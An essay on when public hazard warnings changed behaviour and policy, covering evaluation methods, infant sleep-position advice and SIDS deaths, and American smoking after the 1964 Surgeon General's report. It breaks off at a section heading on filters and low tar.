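# When Hazard Information Changed Behaviour and Policy

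## How to tell whether a warning worked

Hazard information is a public statement that something is dangerous, with or without advice on what to do. Health ministries, scientists, doctors and campaigners issue it in reports, package labels, advertisements and speeches, mostly hoping to change how people behave. Psychologists, economists and public health researchers have studied for decades whether it does, and the same question now arises for warnings about artificial intelligence.

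Most attempts to change behaviour by supplying facts achieve little, but large changes have followed some warnings. For example, American smoking fell by about half in the forty years after the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024), in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, collected meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) and sorted them by what each programme tried to change, such as knowledge, habits, norms or access. They report results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a behaviour among people who went through a programme with the odds among people who did not; 1 means no difference. Programmes that targeted knowledge averaged 1.11, while those that made the behaviour easier, for instance by bringing a vaccination site closer, averaged 4.89. If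 30 of every 100 people would have done the recommended thing anyway, an odds ratio of 1.11 raises that to about 32, and one of 4.89 to about 68. Neither giving information (1.04) nor correcting misinformation (0.94) raised vaccination uptake.

Simple correlations make information look more effective, because people who know more about a subject tend to act differently. Financial knowledge correlates with sound financial behaviour at r = 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When researchers measured the behaviour after the knowledge rather than before it, the correlation fell to 0.09, possibly because people who manage their money well learn about money by doing so.

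These results count against the information deficit model, the view that people fail to act on a risk mainly because they lack facts, and that supplying facts will change what they do. Nerlich (2017) dates the model's appearance in social science to the 1980s, and it has persisted despite much criticism. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, attribute this partly to scientific training, which leads scientists to believe that the public can and does process information rationally.

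The same evidence is more consistent with a weaker claim, that information changes behaviour when certain other conditions hold. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo argue that critics have mostly shown a weak link between textbook knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to science. Information about risks, norms and a person's own ability to act, by contrast, can in their view alter beliefs and feelings, which often correlate with behaviour. The financial example is a reason to discount that correlation, though. The better argument for the weaker claim is that an average over many programmes can hide a few with strong effects. Even Albarracín and colleagues would give basic facts to an audience that has never heard of the behaviour in question, and *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, a review of vaccine hesitancy, acknowledges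 that the deficit approach sometimes works where ignorance is the main barrier.

### Three routes from a warning to a result

After a warning, people may change what they do, producers may change what they sell, and governments may change the rules.

A warning can change behaviour and still do harm if people respond in a way the experts did not intend. *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) describes how, in 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women and others of childbearing age to avoid fish that may be high in mercury, such as shark and swordfish, while also calling seafood an important part of their diet. Households in the target group bought less seafood of every kind, so they took in less of its beneficial fatty acids as well as less mercury. Economists estimated the resulting health loss at about $30 per household,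 compared with a gain of $587 if households had only switched species.

Producers can respond to a warning label even if most customers never read it. They may learn that a hazard is worse than they thought, they may have known all along and relied on their customers' ignorance, or they may fear lawsuits. Robinson and colleagues emphasise competition most, because it can make producers respond strongly even when buyers respond weakly. They illustrate this with made-up figures. Removing a hazard, and the warning label with it, might raise sales by 15 per cent for a firm with no competitors, which may not cover the cost. In a competitive market, a firm that is alone in removing the hazard might gain 40 per cent, and a firm that keeps it after most others have removed it might lose 60 per cent.

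Governments can ban the product, tax it or require a precaution. Legislators and officials then need to take the warning seriously, and the public influences them mainly through what it will tolerate or demand.

The routes also trigger one another, so a law may itself be an effect of information. Kenneth Warner, a tobacco-policy researcher, made this case in *Tobacco* (2004), a Berkeley Media Studies Group memo. Years of public education had disappointed health officials, he wrote, but may have prepared Americans for laws that would once have been unthinkable. He added that smoking bans made smoking less acceptable, but that it had to become somewhat less acceptable before legislators could pass them. Policy can also inform people. In *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a "signalling effect",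 in which the debate over a policy alerts people to a danger and changes their behaviour. Researchers looked for this effect in Barbados, where a tax reduced sales of sugary drinks.

### What would have happened anyway

Saying that a warning worked means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Researchers call the latter the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

Suppose half of a country's households burn charcoal indoors when doctors announce that the fumes are dangerous, and five years later 35 per cent do. Suppose also that charcoal use was already falling by two percentage points a year before the announcement, because people were buying electric stoves. On that trend it would have reached 40 per cent without the warning, so the warning would account for five points of the 15-point fall.

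Suppose instead that charcoal had been getting cheaper and its use had been rising by two points a year. Doctors give the same warning when use is at 50 per cent, and five years later it is at 48. Without the warning, use was heading for 60 per cent, so the effect is 12 points. That is more than twice the effect in the country with the larger fall, though newspapers would call the warning a failure.

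Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to make this comparison with real data. The basic equation is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome at time $t$, $T$ is time, and $X_t$ is 0 before the warning and 1 after it. The earlier trend is $\beta_1$. If time runs from the year of the warning, $\beta_2$ is a sudden jump at that point and $\beta_3$ a change of slope. The country with falling charcoal use has $\beta_0 = 50$, $\beta_1 = -2$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = -1$: use drops by three points a year instead of two. In the country with rising use, $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_3 = -2.4$. Striking out the last two terms gives the counterfactual. Researchers should decide beforehand whether they expect a jump or a change of slope, because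 choosing the shape that best fits the data makes it easy to mistake chance for an effect.

This method's weakness is that it assumes the old trend would have continued. A habit shared by 50 per cent of people, for example, cannot decline by two percentage points a year for more than 25 years. A comparison population helps show what would have happened otherwise. Craig and colleagues describe how evaluators compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018, with those in England, which had no similar policy. Such comparisons are harder for warnings than for prices because news of a warning spreads across borders, and a population that has heard it is a poor control.

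A new law further complicates the estimate. Suppose the country with rising charcoal use taxed charcoal two years after the announcement, and the tax produced eight of the 12 points. If legislators wanted the revenue and would have passed the tax anyway, the warning accounts for four points. If they passed it only because the doctors had alarmed voters, the warning accounts for all 12, four through information alone and eight through the higher price.

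### Where estimates go wrong

Earlier trends matter in real cases too. *Environmental changes to reduce self-harm on an adolescent inpatient psychiatric ward* found no significant reduction after the changes once it accounted for the fact that self-harm on the ward had already been falling for two years. A simple before-and-after comparison might not have shown that earlier decline.

When officials issue a warning because the latest figures look alarming, a later fall may not be due to the warning. Where figures vary by chance, the year after a record will usually be lower whatever anyone does. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, discusses Connecticut, where traffic deaths hit a record in 1955 and the governor ordered a crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell looked at a longer series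 and found that deaths varied from year to year, and that the 1956 fall was barely larger than several others. The record had probably prompted the crackdown, so some fall was likely anyway. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown did some good, noting that deaths did not rise again in the following years.

Taxes, laws, new products and court cases often arrive within a few years of a warning, and a single national data series is not enough to separate their effects from the warning's. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest comparing places that introduced a measure at different dates, or checking an outcome that the measure should not have affected.

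A change in how an outcome is measured can be mistaken for an effect of the warning. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use the example of Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events were about 11 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied. But Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and a new test can alter how many cases doctors record. Surveys can also mislead, because some people may stop admitting to a habit once they have heard that it is dangerous. Deaths are harder to misreport but can follow a change in behaviour by decades. For lung cancer, Lopez Bernal and colleagues think it may be better to track smoking prevalence instead.

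Critics can always think of another explanation, so researchers need a rule for when to stop considering new ones. Campbell's rule was that a rival explanation counts only if it is plausible in the particular setting, and that researchers should then check it. In Connecticut, that meant looking up weather records and sales of safety belts.

A different error can occur in choosing cases, before anyone looks at a trend. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examined a popular theory that tight government control over labour helped economic growth. Scholars had based the theory on fast-growing countries with such control, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. Geddes, a political scientist, scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression. Within East Asia, repression statistically accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across a wide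 sample of developing countries, including many slow-growing ones that had also repressed labour, it accounted for 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative.

Studying only famous warnings can mislead people about what makes a warning work. Even if every warning before a large change included a clear instruction, that would not show that the instruction mattered unless the warnings people ignored were also checked and found to lack one. Seat belts are a useful case because many drivers knew the risk but did not buckle up until laws required it.

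### Eight conditions

The candidates for explaining why some warnings led to so much more than others are these:

- Cheap substitute: another product or act gives most of the same benefit with less of the hazard, at little extra cost.
- Harm to the actor: the danger falls mainly on the person who takes the risk.
- Clear instruction: the warning includes a specific act that people are able to carry out.
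- Supportive norm: people share an expectation that others will take the safer course, and uphold it by approval and disapproval.
- Price: the hazardous choice costs more than it did, or the safer one costs less.
- Enforced law: a rule forbids the hazard or requires the precaution, and people who break it can expect a penalty.
- Few producers able to change the product: a small number of firms can remove the hazard for everyone who buys from them.
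- Deadline or visible event: a fixed date, or something that people can see happen, gives them a reason to act now.

The averages that Albarracín and colleagues collected give a rough idea of what to expect from some of these. A cheap substitute resembles what they call access, their strongest category. Norms and material incentives have small effects, with odds ratios from 1.53 to 2.47. But Albarracín and colleagues count a tax on alcohol (5.92) as access, so price may have a stronger effect than their figure for incentives suggests. Training in a specific behaviour (1.99) does better than knowledge, which fits the idea that instructions matter. The interviews in *Women's perceptions of breast cancer risk and prevention* also fit this idea, because participants wanted above all to know what they could do themselves, though the interviews don't show whether they would follow such advice.

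The evidence on enforced law is mixed. Legal and administrative sanctions averaged 0.80, an effect that Albarracín and colleagues class as negligible and that is, if anything, in the wrong direction. But that average covers bans and penalties of many kinds. They also report small to medium effects for deterrence programmes, and success in many places for COVID-19 vaccination mandates, so the effect of a law may depend largely on its enforcement. They have no category for harm to the actor, the number of producers or deadlines, so evidence on those has to come from history.

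A condition is necessary if no warning leads to a large change without it. It is sufficient if every warning that meets it leads to a large change. A single success without the condition refutes the claim that it is necessary, so a collection of successes is enough to test that. Only failures can test whether it is sufficient. A condition is helpful if it makes a large change more likely:

$$P(\text{change} \mid \text{warning, condition}) > P(\text{change} \mid \text{warning, no condition})$$

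*Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) applies this idea to a theory about revolutions. A foreign threat may make a revolution more likely without always causing one, and showing this requires comparing how often revolutions occur with and without such a threat.

Most of the eight conditions are probably helpful rather than necessary, because one can substitute for another. A tax may change behaviour as a norm would, and buyers need no instructions when a manufacturer removes the hazard at the factory. A condition can therefore be missing from several successes and still have been decisive in others.

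## Advice on infant sleep position: information with a free alternative

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after an autopsy, an examination of the scene and a review of the medical history. It is most common between one and three months of age. Before the 1990s it killed 5,000 to 6,000 American infants a year, according to *Reduction in SIDS Deaths Helps Bring Low Infant Mortality*, a 1996 announcement by the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. Doctors then began telling parents not to lay babies on their stomachs to sleep. Within four years most parents who had done this had stopped, and the death rate had fallen by more than a third, although no law required the change and nobody paid for it. This is probably the best example of hazard information working almost alone.

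### The advice that came before

Doctors had helped persuade parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. For *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues read 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all favoured putting babies to sleep on the back or side. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten its head. Other authors repeated these untested reasons, and some books continued to recommend the front until 1988.

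Parents seem to have followed this advice too. Stomach sleeping spread in several countries. In the Netherlands, the SIDS rate rose with it, from 44 per 100,000 births in 1969 to between 108 and 131 during 1977–1987, according to *An analysis of trends in the incidence of sudden infant death*. Part of that rise may have occurred because doctors were using the diagnosis more often.

Evidence against putting infants to sleep on their front existed long before the advice changed. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the published studies in order of date to find when the combined results would have made the danger clear. By 1970 two studies had compared front with back sleeping. In the two combined, the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for infants who slept on their front (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Nobody combined them at the time, and nobody published another study of the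 question between 1970 and 1986, though several researchers were collecting data.

The old advice also made the harm of front sleeping harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as better living conditions. While doctors recommended front sleeping, these families used it, so it looked safer than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. Front sleeping multiplied the odds of death by 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and by 6.91 in later studies.

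Gilbert and colleagues conclude that a systematic review could have exposed the danger at least 15 years before 1988, about two decades before American paediatricians changed their advice. They estimate that the delay led to 11,000 infant deaths in England and Wales and at least 50,000 in the rest of Europe, the United States and Australasia. These estimates are crude because they depend on SIDS staying at the low rate that Britain reached just after its campaign. Two studies with a confidence interval reaching almost to 1 would also have been weak evidence for reversing standard advice. Gilbert and colleagues accept that the result might only have prompted more research, but that research would probably have settled the matter well before 1990.

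### The advice changes

Peter Fleming, a Bristol paediatrician, recalls in *The accidental epidemiologist* (2018) that he added sleeping position to a study begun in 1987 because it seemed an unlikely cause of SIDS and would be easy to rule out. Babies who slept on their fronts turned out to be almost ten times as likely to die. While sceptical reviewers held up publication, the researchers told midwives, family doctors and health visitors (nurses who visit families with young children) about the result at small meetings around the county of Avon in 1989. They were not yet sure they were right. By the time the study was published in July 1990, SIDS deaths in Avon had fallen by more than half.

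Wigfield, Fleming and colleagues (1992), in *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained*, found that the share of healthy comparison babies sleeping on their fronts had fallen from 58 to 28 per cent. That is a very large response to some local meetings and the publicity around them, though Fleming overstates it when he writes that by late 1989 the team could find no babies in Avon who routinely slept on their fronts. A national campaign followed in December 1991, after the television presenter Anne Diamond lost a son to SIDS and pressed the government to act.

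In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended in 1992 that parents lay babies on their sides or backs. In 1994 federal agencies, paediatricians and SIDS charities launched the Back to Sleep campaign, which used brochures, posters, videos and public service announcements. *Factors associated with the transition to nonprone sleep positions of infants* (1998), by Marian Willinger and colleagues, reports annual telephone surveys of about 1,000 people who looked after a young baby at night. Interviewers asked how they usually put the baby down. The share who said on the stomach fell from 70 per cent in 1992 to 24 per cent in 1996, while back sleeping rose from 13 to 35 per cent and side sleeping from 15 to 39 per cent. Over the same period the SIDS rate fell by about 38 per cent.

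The odds that a baby slept on its back or side rose about sevenfold, a larger increase than the average Albarracín and colleagues found even for programmes that made a behaviour easier. The comparison is rough because the sleep surveys had no control group, but few information campaigns have had an effect nearly this large.

Much of the change came before the campaign was well under way. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* (1996), a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives slightly different survey figures, in which stomach sleeping fell from 78 per cent in 1992 to 43 per cent in 1994. The paediatricians' recommendation, and the doctors and news reports that passed it on, may have contributed as much to the change as the brochures.

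### Whether the advice caused the fall

A simple calculation shows whether the change in behaviour was large enough to explain the change in deaths. If a share $p$ of babies sleep on their stomachs, and doing so multiplies the risk of death by $R$, then

$$\text{SIDS rate} \propto 1 + p(R-1)$$

With $R = 2.95$, the estimate from before the advice changed, a drop in $p$ from 0.70 to 0.24 lowers the rate by 38 per cent. With $R = 6.91$, it lowers the rate by 53 per cent. The 38 per cent figure is about the right size, but its exact match with the observed fall is partly luck, because SIDS was already declining and side sleeping carries some extra risk.

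According to the CDC report, the rate fell by only 1.6 per cent a year between 1983 and 1990. If it had kept falling at that pace from its 1992 level of 120 per 100,000 births, it would have been about 115 in 1995, but it was about 84.

Other countries changed their advice at different times, which allows a better test. The Netherlands began its campaign in 1987, and by 1989 its SIDS rate had fallen to 70 per 100,000. The American rate was 137 in 1987 and 139 in 1989. A medical advance common to rich countries would not have produced that difference. The Dutch figures should be read with some caution because deaths from other causes were also falling and pathologists examined only 50 to 60 per cent of the infants who died. Within Britain, deaths in Avon halved more than a year before the rest of the country had a campaign.

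NCEMCH, an American centre for maternal and child health education, compiled longer-run figures. Subtracting SIDS deaths from all deaths between one month and one year of age gives only a rough rate for other causes, because a few SIDS deaths occur in the first month.

| Country | Campaign began | SIDS, 1990 | SIDS, 2005 | Other causes, 1990 | Other causes, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1987 | 56 | 10 | 174 | 110 |
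| Norway | 1990 | 170 | 30 | 140 | 70 |
| England and Wales | 1991 | 170 | 30 | 160 | 130 |
| New Zealand | 1991 | 290 | 80 | 131 | 110 |
| United States | 1994 | 130 | 54 | 208 | 180 |

*Deaths per 100,000 live births.*

SIDS deaths fell by more than half in England and Wales, New Zealand and the United States, while other infant deaths fell by less than a fifth. Norway's figures are weaker evidence that the campaign worked, because other infant deaths there halved as well.

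These figures also help test for diagnostic shift, the possibility that coroners and doctors gave the same deaths a different name. If this explained most of the fall in SIDS, other categories should have grown, but in Canada they hardly did. *Temporal trends in sudden infant death syndrome in Canada* reports that SIDS fell by 43.8 deaths per 100,000 births between 1991–95 and 2001–05, while the only related category to grow, a residual group of suffocation deaths, rose by 1.2.

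In the United States relabelling mattered more, mostly after 1999. *Sudden unexpected infant death* (SUID) combines SIDS, accidental suffocation in bed and deaths of unknown cause, so moving a death between the three does not change the SUID rate. According to Riehle-Colarusso's *Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths* (2026), that rate fell by 39 per cent, from 154.6 per 100,000 births in 1990 to 93.9 in 1999. It hardly changed after that, though the recorded SIDS rate kept falling. *Changes in the classification of sudden unexpected infant deaths* (2005) attributes about 90 per cent of the SIDS decline between 1999 and 2001 to rises in the other two categories. Comparing the SIDS and SUID rates suggests that relabelling accounts for roughly a fifth of the American fall in SIDS between 1990 and 2005.

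The effect of the sleep advice is harder to separate from the general improvement in infant survival. In a study published in *Pediatrics*, Richard Goldstein of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues analysed 947,156 American infant deaths from 1983 to 2012. SIDS fell by 71 per cent over those years, while infant deaths from other causes fell by 38 to 43 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Non-Sleep Factors Also Key to SIDS Risk Reduction* (2015). Goldstein attributes the background decline partly to less smoking, fewer teenage pregnancies and better care of premature babies. If SIDS would have fallen by about 40 per cent anyway, the sleep advice could explain less than half of its decline.

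That assumption may overstate the effect of background trends. Gilbert and colleagues note that in Britain, SIDS and respiratory deaths combined stayed level through the 1970s and 1980s while infant deaths from all other causes fell. But the spread of stomach sleeping may have cancelled out an improvement in those years. Goldstein also excludes 1994 to 1996, the years just after Back to Sleep began, from the background explanation. The advice therefore probably caused most of the sharp fall in the mid-1990s but a smaller part of the decline over three decades.

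### Why so many parents could comply

Laying a baby on its back costs nothing. Parents already put the baby down every night, so they had no new task to remember and could start the same evening. The danger was to their own child, which gave them a very strong motive to change. Manufacturers sold the same cots and mattresses whichever position babies slept in, so no industry had a reason to dispute the evidence or lobby against the campaign. Willinger listed industry among the partners in the campaign's success.

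First-time parents also had no habit to change. Mothers who already had a child had 1.68 times the odds of using the stomach position, perhaps because it had seemed to work the first time.

Putting babies to sleep on their backs had some drawbacks, however. Babies sleep longer on their fronts, and many parents feared that a baby on its back would choke. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) cites a study of 111 babies in which those on their backs still spat up but had no serious breathing trouble. Back sleeping roughly doubles the risk of a flattened head, though this usually corrects itself.

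The instruction was clear but at first partly wrong, because it accepted side sleeping. Babies laid on their sides often roll over, some of them onto their stomachs, and in pooled studies the risk of SIDS was 36 per cent higher on the side than on the back. The American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its approval of side sleeping in 1996. In New Zealand, back sleeping rose from 24.4 per cent in 1992 to 72.3 per cent in 2005, and *The continuing decline in SIDS mortality* estimates that this increase could account for a 39 to 48 per cent fall in deaths. Correcting the instruction may therefore have saved many more lives after the first campaign.

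### Nurses, grandmothers and uneven uptake

Some groups of parents were slower than others to change how their infants slept. In the American surveys, 43 per cent of Black infants slept on their stomachs in 1995 and 1996, compared with 29 per cent of all infants in 1995 and 24 per cent in 1996. Parents in southern states were also slower to change, and the CDC report shows that SIDS fell by 10 per cent there between 1983–89 and 1990–94, compared with 23 per cent in the West. Years later there was still a gap between Black and white infants, with 53 per cent of Black infants and 75 per cent of white infants sleeping on their backs, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

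Mothers' choice of sleep position depended partly on the people around them. NICHD's *SIDS Rate Drops as More Babies are Placed to Sleep* summarises interviews with 394 mothers in Washington, DC, soon after they gave birth and again three to seven months later. Mothers were more likely to put their babies to sleep on their stomachs if they had seen hospital nurses do so, or if the baby's grandmother lived with them. Many of those grandmothers would have raised their own children when doctors recommended that position. Low income also predicted stomach sleeping.

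About a third of the mothers who had planned not to put their babies to sleep on their stomachs were doing so at the second interview, most often because the baby seemed more comfortable that way. They had heard the advice and meant to follow it, so more leaflets would probably not have helped them much, but a nurse who laid every newborn on its back might have. In Avon, midwives and health visitors had given families the advice in person, which may be one reason it worked there without advertising.

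### The stall and the federal campaign

American SUID rates have stayed close to their 1999 level. One reason is that most parents whom the advice could easily persuade already follow it. Ding, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, note that a fifth of mothers still do not put their infants to sleep on their backs.

Many of the remaining deaths also involve hazards that are harder to avoid. The Nation's Health, a public health newspaper, describes a study in which the share of SIDS deaths in adult beds rose from 23.4 to 45.4 per cent after Back to Sleep began. SIDS roughly halved, so the number of deaths in adult beds may hardly have changed. Riehle-Colarusso reports that about three-quarters of 4,861 deaths between 2020 and 2024 involved unsafe sleeping conditions, which include soft bedding and shared beds as well as position. Avoiding a shared bed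 can require a cot, space for it and a parent willing to get up after every feed. Sixty-nine per cent of the infants who died had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

The SUID rate rose from 92.9 per 100,000 births in 2020 to 100.9 in 2022. CDC's *Trends in SUID Rates by Cause of Death, 1990–2024* (2024, updated August 2026) gives a rate of 93.6 for 2024. About 3,400 infants a year still die suddenly and unexpectedly.

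The federal campaign, by then called Safe to Sleep, lost its staff on 1 April 2025, when the government closed the National Institutes of Health office that ran it, according to MediaPost's *Infant Death Prevention Campaign Latest Trump Casualty*. The office had distributed millions of publications a year. First Candle, a charity that had taken part from the start, told The Public's Radio that it would continue its own work but could not replace the federal money (*NIH cuts baby 'Safe to Sleep' team. Here's what parents should know*). In October 2026 the campaign's website was still online, with a page for ordering materials, and still named NICHD as the campaign's leader.

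The rise between 2020 and 2022 came before the office closed, and the latest national rate is for 2024, so the effect of the closure is not yet known. Doctors, nurses and relatives can still pass the advice to new parents, but the families most at risk may be those who hear it least from these sources.

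## Smoking after 1964: information, prices and laws

The smoking warnings of the 1950s and 1960s were harder to follow than the advice to lay babies on their backs, which no industry opposed. Smokers who believed the warnings had to give up an addictive drug, while the companies that sold it tried to persuade them that the danger was unproven.

American smoking still fell, though far more slowly than stomach sleeping did. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a review of ways to help heavy smokers, reports that 52 per cent of men and 34 per cent of women smoked in 1965, or about 42 per cent of all adults. By 2004 the share had halved to 21 per cent, but the number of smokers had hardly changed because the population had grown. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, reports a Gallup poll in which 11 per cent of adults smoked cigarettes, matching Gallup's record low.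 ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) also gives 2025 as a record low.

During those sixty years, governments also taxed cigarettes, restricted their advertising and limited where people could smoke. This makes it much harder than with sleep position to tell how much of the change came from information.

### The report and the measures that followed

When the Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, warned about smoking in 1964, the danger was already known. In 1959 an earlier Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, had named smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer, but he did so in a medical journal and the public paid little attention.

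Luther Terry, Burney's successor, took more care over both the evidence and the publicity. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) describes how Terry drew up a list of about 150 scientists and let medical associations, government agencies and the industry's Tobacco Institute reject any name. He also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The ten members chosen met in secret. Terry released their report on Saturday 11 January 1964, to limit the effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. About 200 reporters had an hour to read it and could not leave until the press conference ended.

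The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, that its effect far outweighs that of all other factors, and that the more limited data on women suggested the same. It called for "appropriate remedial action" without saying what that should be. Terry had planned a second inquiry to recommend measures, but it never fully took place. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, had already said that the federal government should not tell citizens to stop smoking. The committee also described smoking as a habit rather than an addiction, a judgement a later Surgeon General reversed in 1988.

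Other measures arrived piecemeal over the following decades:

| Date | Event | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Wide press coverage of studies linking smoking to cancer | Information |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | Information |
| 1964–72 | States raise taxes, and the real price of cigarettes rises every year | Price |
| 1966 | Warning labels on all packs | Information required by law |
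| 1967–70 | Anti-smoking messages on television and radio | Information, in airtime that a federal rule required |
| 1971 | Ban on television and radio advertising | Law |
| From 1973 | State and local limits on smoking in public places | Law |
| 1983 | Federal tax doubles to 16 cents a pack, its first rise since 1951 | Price |
| 1998 | Settlement between 46 states and tobacco companies limits marketing to young people | Legal settlement |

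The pack label understated the report's findings, telling smokers that cigarettes "may be hazardous" when the committee had been certain about lung cancer. The law that required the label also barred the Federal Trade Commission from imposing new controls on cigarette advertising for four years, and observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange. *Public health benefits from pictorial health warnings on US cigarette packs* (Levy, Mays and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2014–15 survey of 2,227 American smokers in which only 11.8 per cent had noticed the labels often or very often in the past month.

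### Short falls in cigarette sales

Sales and tax records are a better guide to the first responses than surveys, because smokers understate how much they smoke. Cigarette sales per adult rose every year from 1950 to 1963 except in 1953 and 1954, when the press first gave wide coverage to the cancer studies. They fell by 6 per cent in 1954, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*.

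*Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews more than a dozen statistical studies of events like this one in the United States and Britain. Most found that consumption fell by 3 to 8 per cent in the year of the event. Many of the researchers concluded that it soon returned to its earlier level, but some thought that part of the fall was permanent.

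Broadcasters carried anti-smoking messages from 1967 to 1970, longer than a news story lasts. A federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required them to air opposing views on controversial subjects, and the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded the regulator to apply it to cigarette advertisements. Stations had to give anti-smoking messages free airtime worth tens of millions of dollars, and the three main networks carried 1,300 of them in 1968. Consumption fell 5 per cent, from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, which Warner describes as the first four-year decline since the cigarette appeared.

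Estimates of the broadcasts' own effect range from almost nothing to 14 per cent. Lewit, Coate and Grossman studied young people separately in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*. According to *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, they found that the broadcasts cut teenage smoking by 5.2 per cent in the first year but had lost their novelty by the second.

Researchers disagree most about the advertising ban, because it also ended the free anti-smoking messages. Hamilton estimated that cigarette advertising had raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per person a year and that the messages had lowered it by 531. If both numbers were right, the ban increased smoking by 436 cigarettes per person a year. Consumption did rise after the messages stopped. However, none of these studies could measure the effect on children of growing up without cigarette commercials,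 which may have mattered more in the long run.

Researchers also disagree about whether the report affected smoking in 1964. Annual consumption dipped that year, but Sloan, Smith and Taylor found no decline in sales that they could link to the report. Warner has argued that level sales were themselves evidence of an effect, because on the earlier trend they would have kept rising. As in the example of the country where charcoal use was climbing before doctors gave their warning, this argument depends on how long the rise would have continued.

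### Who responded

A total can also stay flat while two groups within it move in opposite directions. In *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, Aizer and Stroud (2010) used records of 50,142 women who received care during pregnancy at 12 American teaching hospitals between 1959 and 1966. The hospitals recorded smoking at the time, so the data do not depend on women remembering their smoking years later.

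Before the report, 47 per cent of the women smoked. Those who had not finished high school were about five percentage points more likely to smoke than those who had, and by 1966 the gap was close to ten points. High school graduates cut down immediately after the report came out in January 1964, the others smoked slightly more than before, and the total number of cigarettes smoked stayed the same.

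Aizer and Stroud tested whether graduates had only become more embarrassed to admit that they smoked. They looked at cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in blood samples from some of the women. The link between schooling and low cotinine grew 40 per cent stronger after the report, so the change in smoking was real. There was no similar split by income or cognitive ability in 1964.

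The contrast was less sharp when Aizer and Stroud followed the same mothers from one pregnancy to the next. The share who smoked fell by similar amounts in both groups, though cigarettes per day fell twice as much among graduates. Some less educated women evidently did respond. Women who smoked at least a pack a day hardly changed, regardless of schooling, as one would expect with an addiction.

James (2024), in *Smoking, information, and education*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where people with more schooling smoked less after the Royal College of Physicians linked smoking to lung cancer in March 1962. People who owned a television or read newspapers did not respond more than others, and James concludes that the education groups differed in how they processed the information rather than in whether it reached them.

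That conclusion fits what people already knew. Most had heard the warning, though many were not convinced. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British report, notes that a 1960 government survey found that most of the population knew of the association between smoking and lung cancer. In the United States, 83 per cent of people polled in 1954 had recently heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, but only 41 per cent believed it. In 1966, two years after the Surgeon General's report, 40 per cent called smoking a major cause of the disease.

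Doctors were much easier to convince. The share who smoked fell from 60 per cent in 1949 to 30 per cent in 1964, while smoking rose in the country as a whole, and by 2006–07 it was about 2 per cent. Doctors paid the same prices and lived under the same laws as everyone else, so the early fall is strong evidence that information can change behaviour without a change in prices or laws. But unlike most people, doctors could read the studies for themselves, saw patients die of lung cancer and worked among colleagues who were quitting.

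Colleagues and neighbours seem to have mattered outside medicine too. In cities where people lived mostly among others with similar schooling, four extra years of education was associated with a fall of nearly four percentage points in a pregnant woman's chance of smoking after the report, compared with under one point in less segregated cities. Educated neighbours may have passed on the news, or it may be easier to stop when the people nearby have stopped.

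Ignorance of the harm explains how the education gap in smoking began better than why it lasted. Among pregnant women, the gap widened until the 1980s but had returned to its original size by 2006, which Aizer and Stroud take as a sign that knowledge had spread. Among adults generally, it did not close. Warner wrote in 2004 that fewer than 10 per cent of college graduates smoked, compared with over 30 per cent of the least educated, though the two groups had smoked at similar rates in the early 1960s. In Norway, *Beliefs about harms of cigarette smoking among Norwegian adults* found that people with more education were only slightly more convinced that smoking is harmful, a difference too small to explain the gap in smoking.

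### Filters, low tar and manufactured doubt

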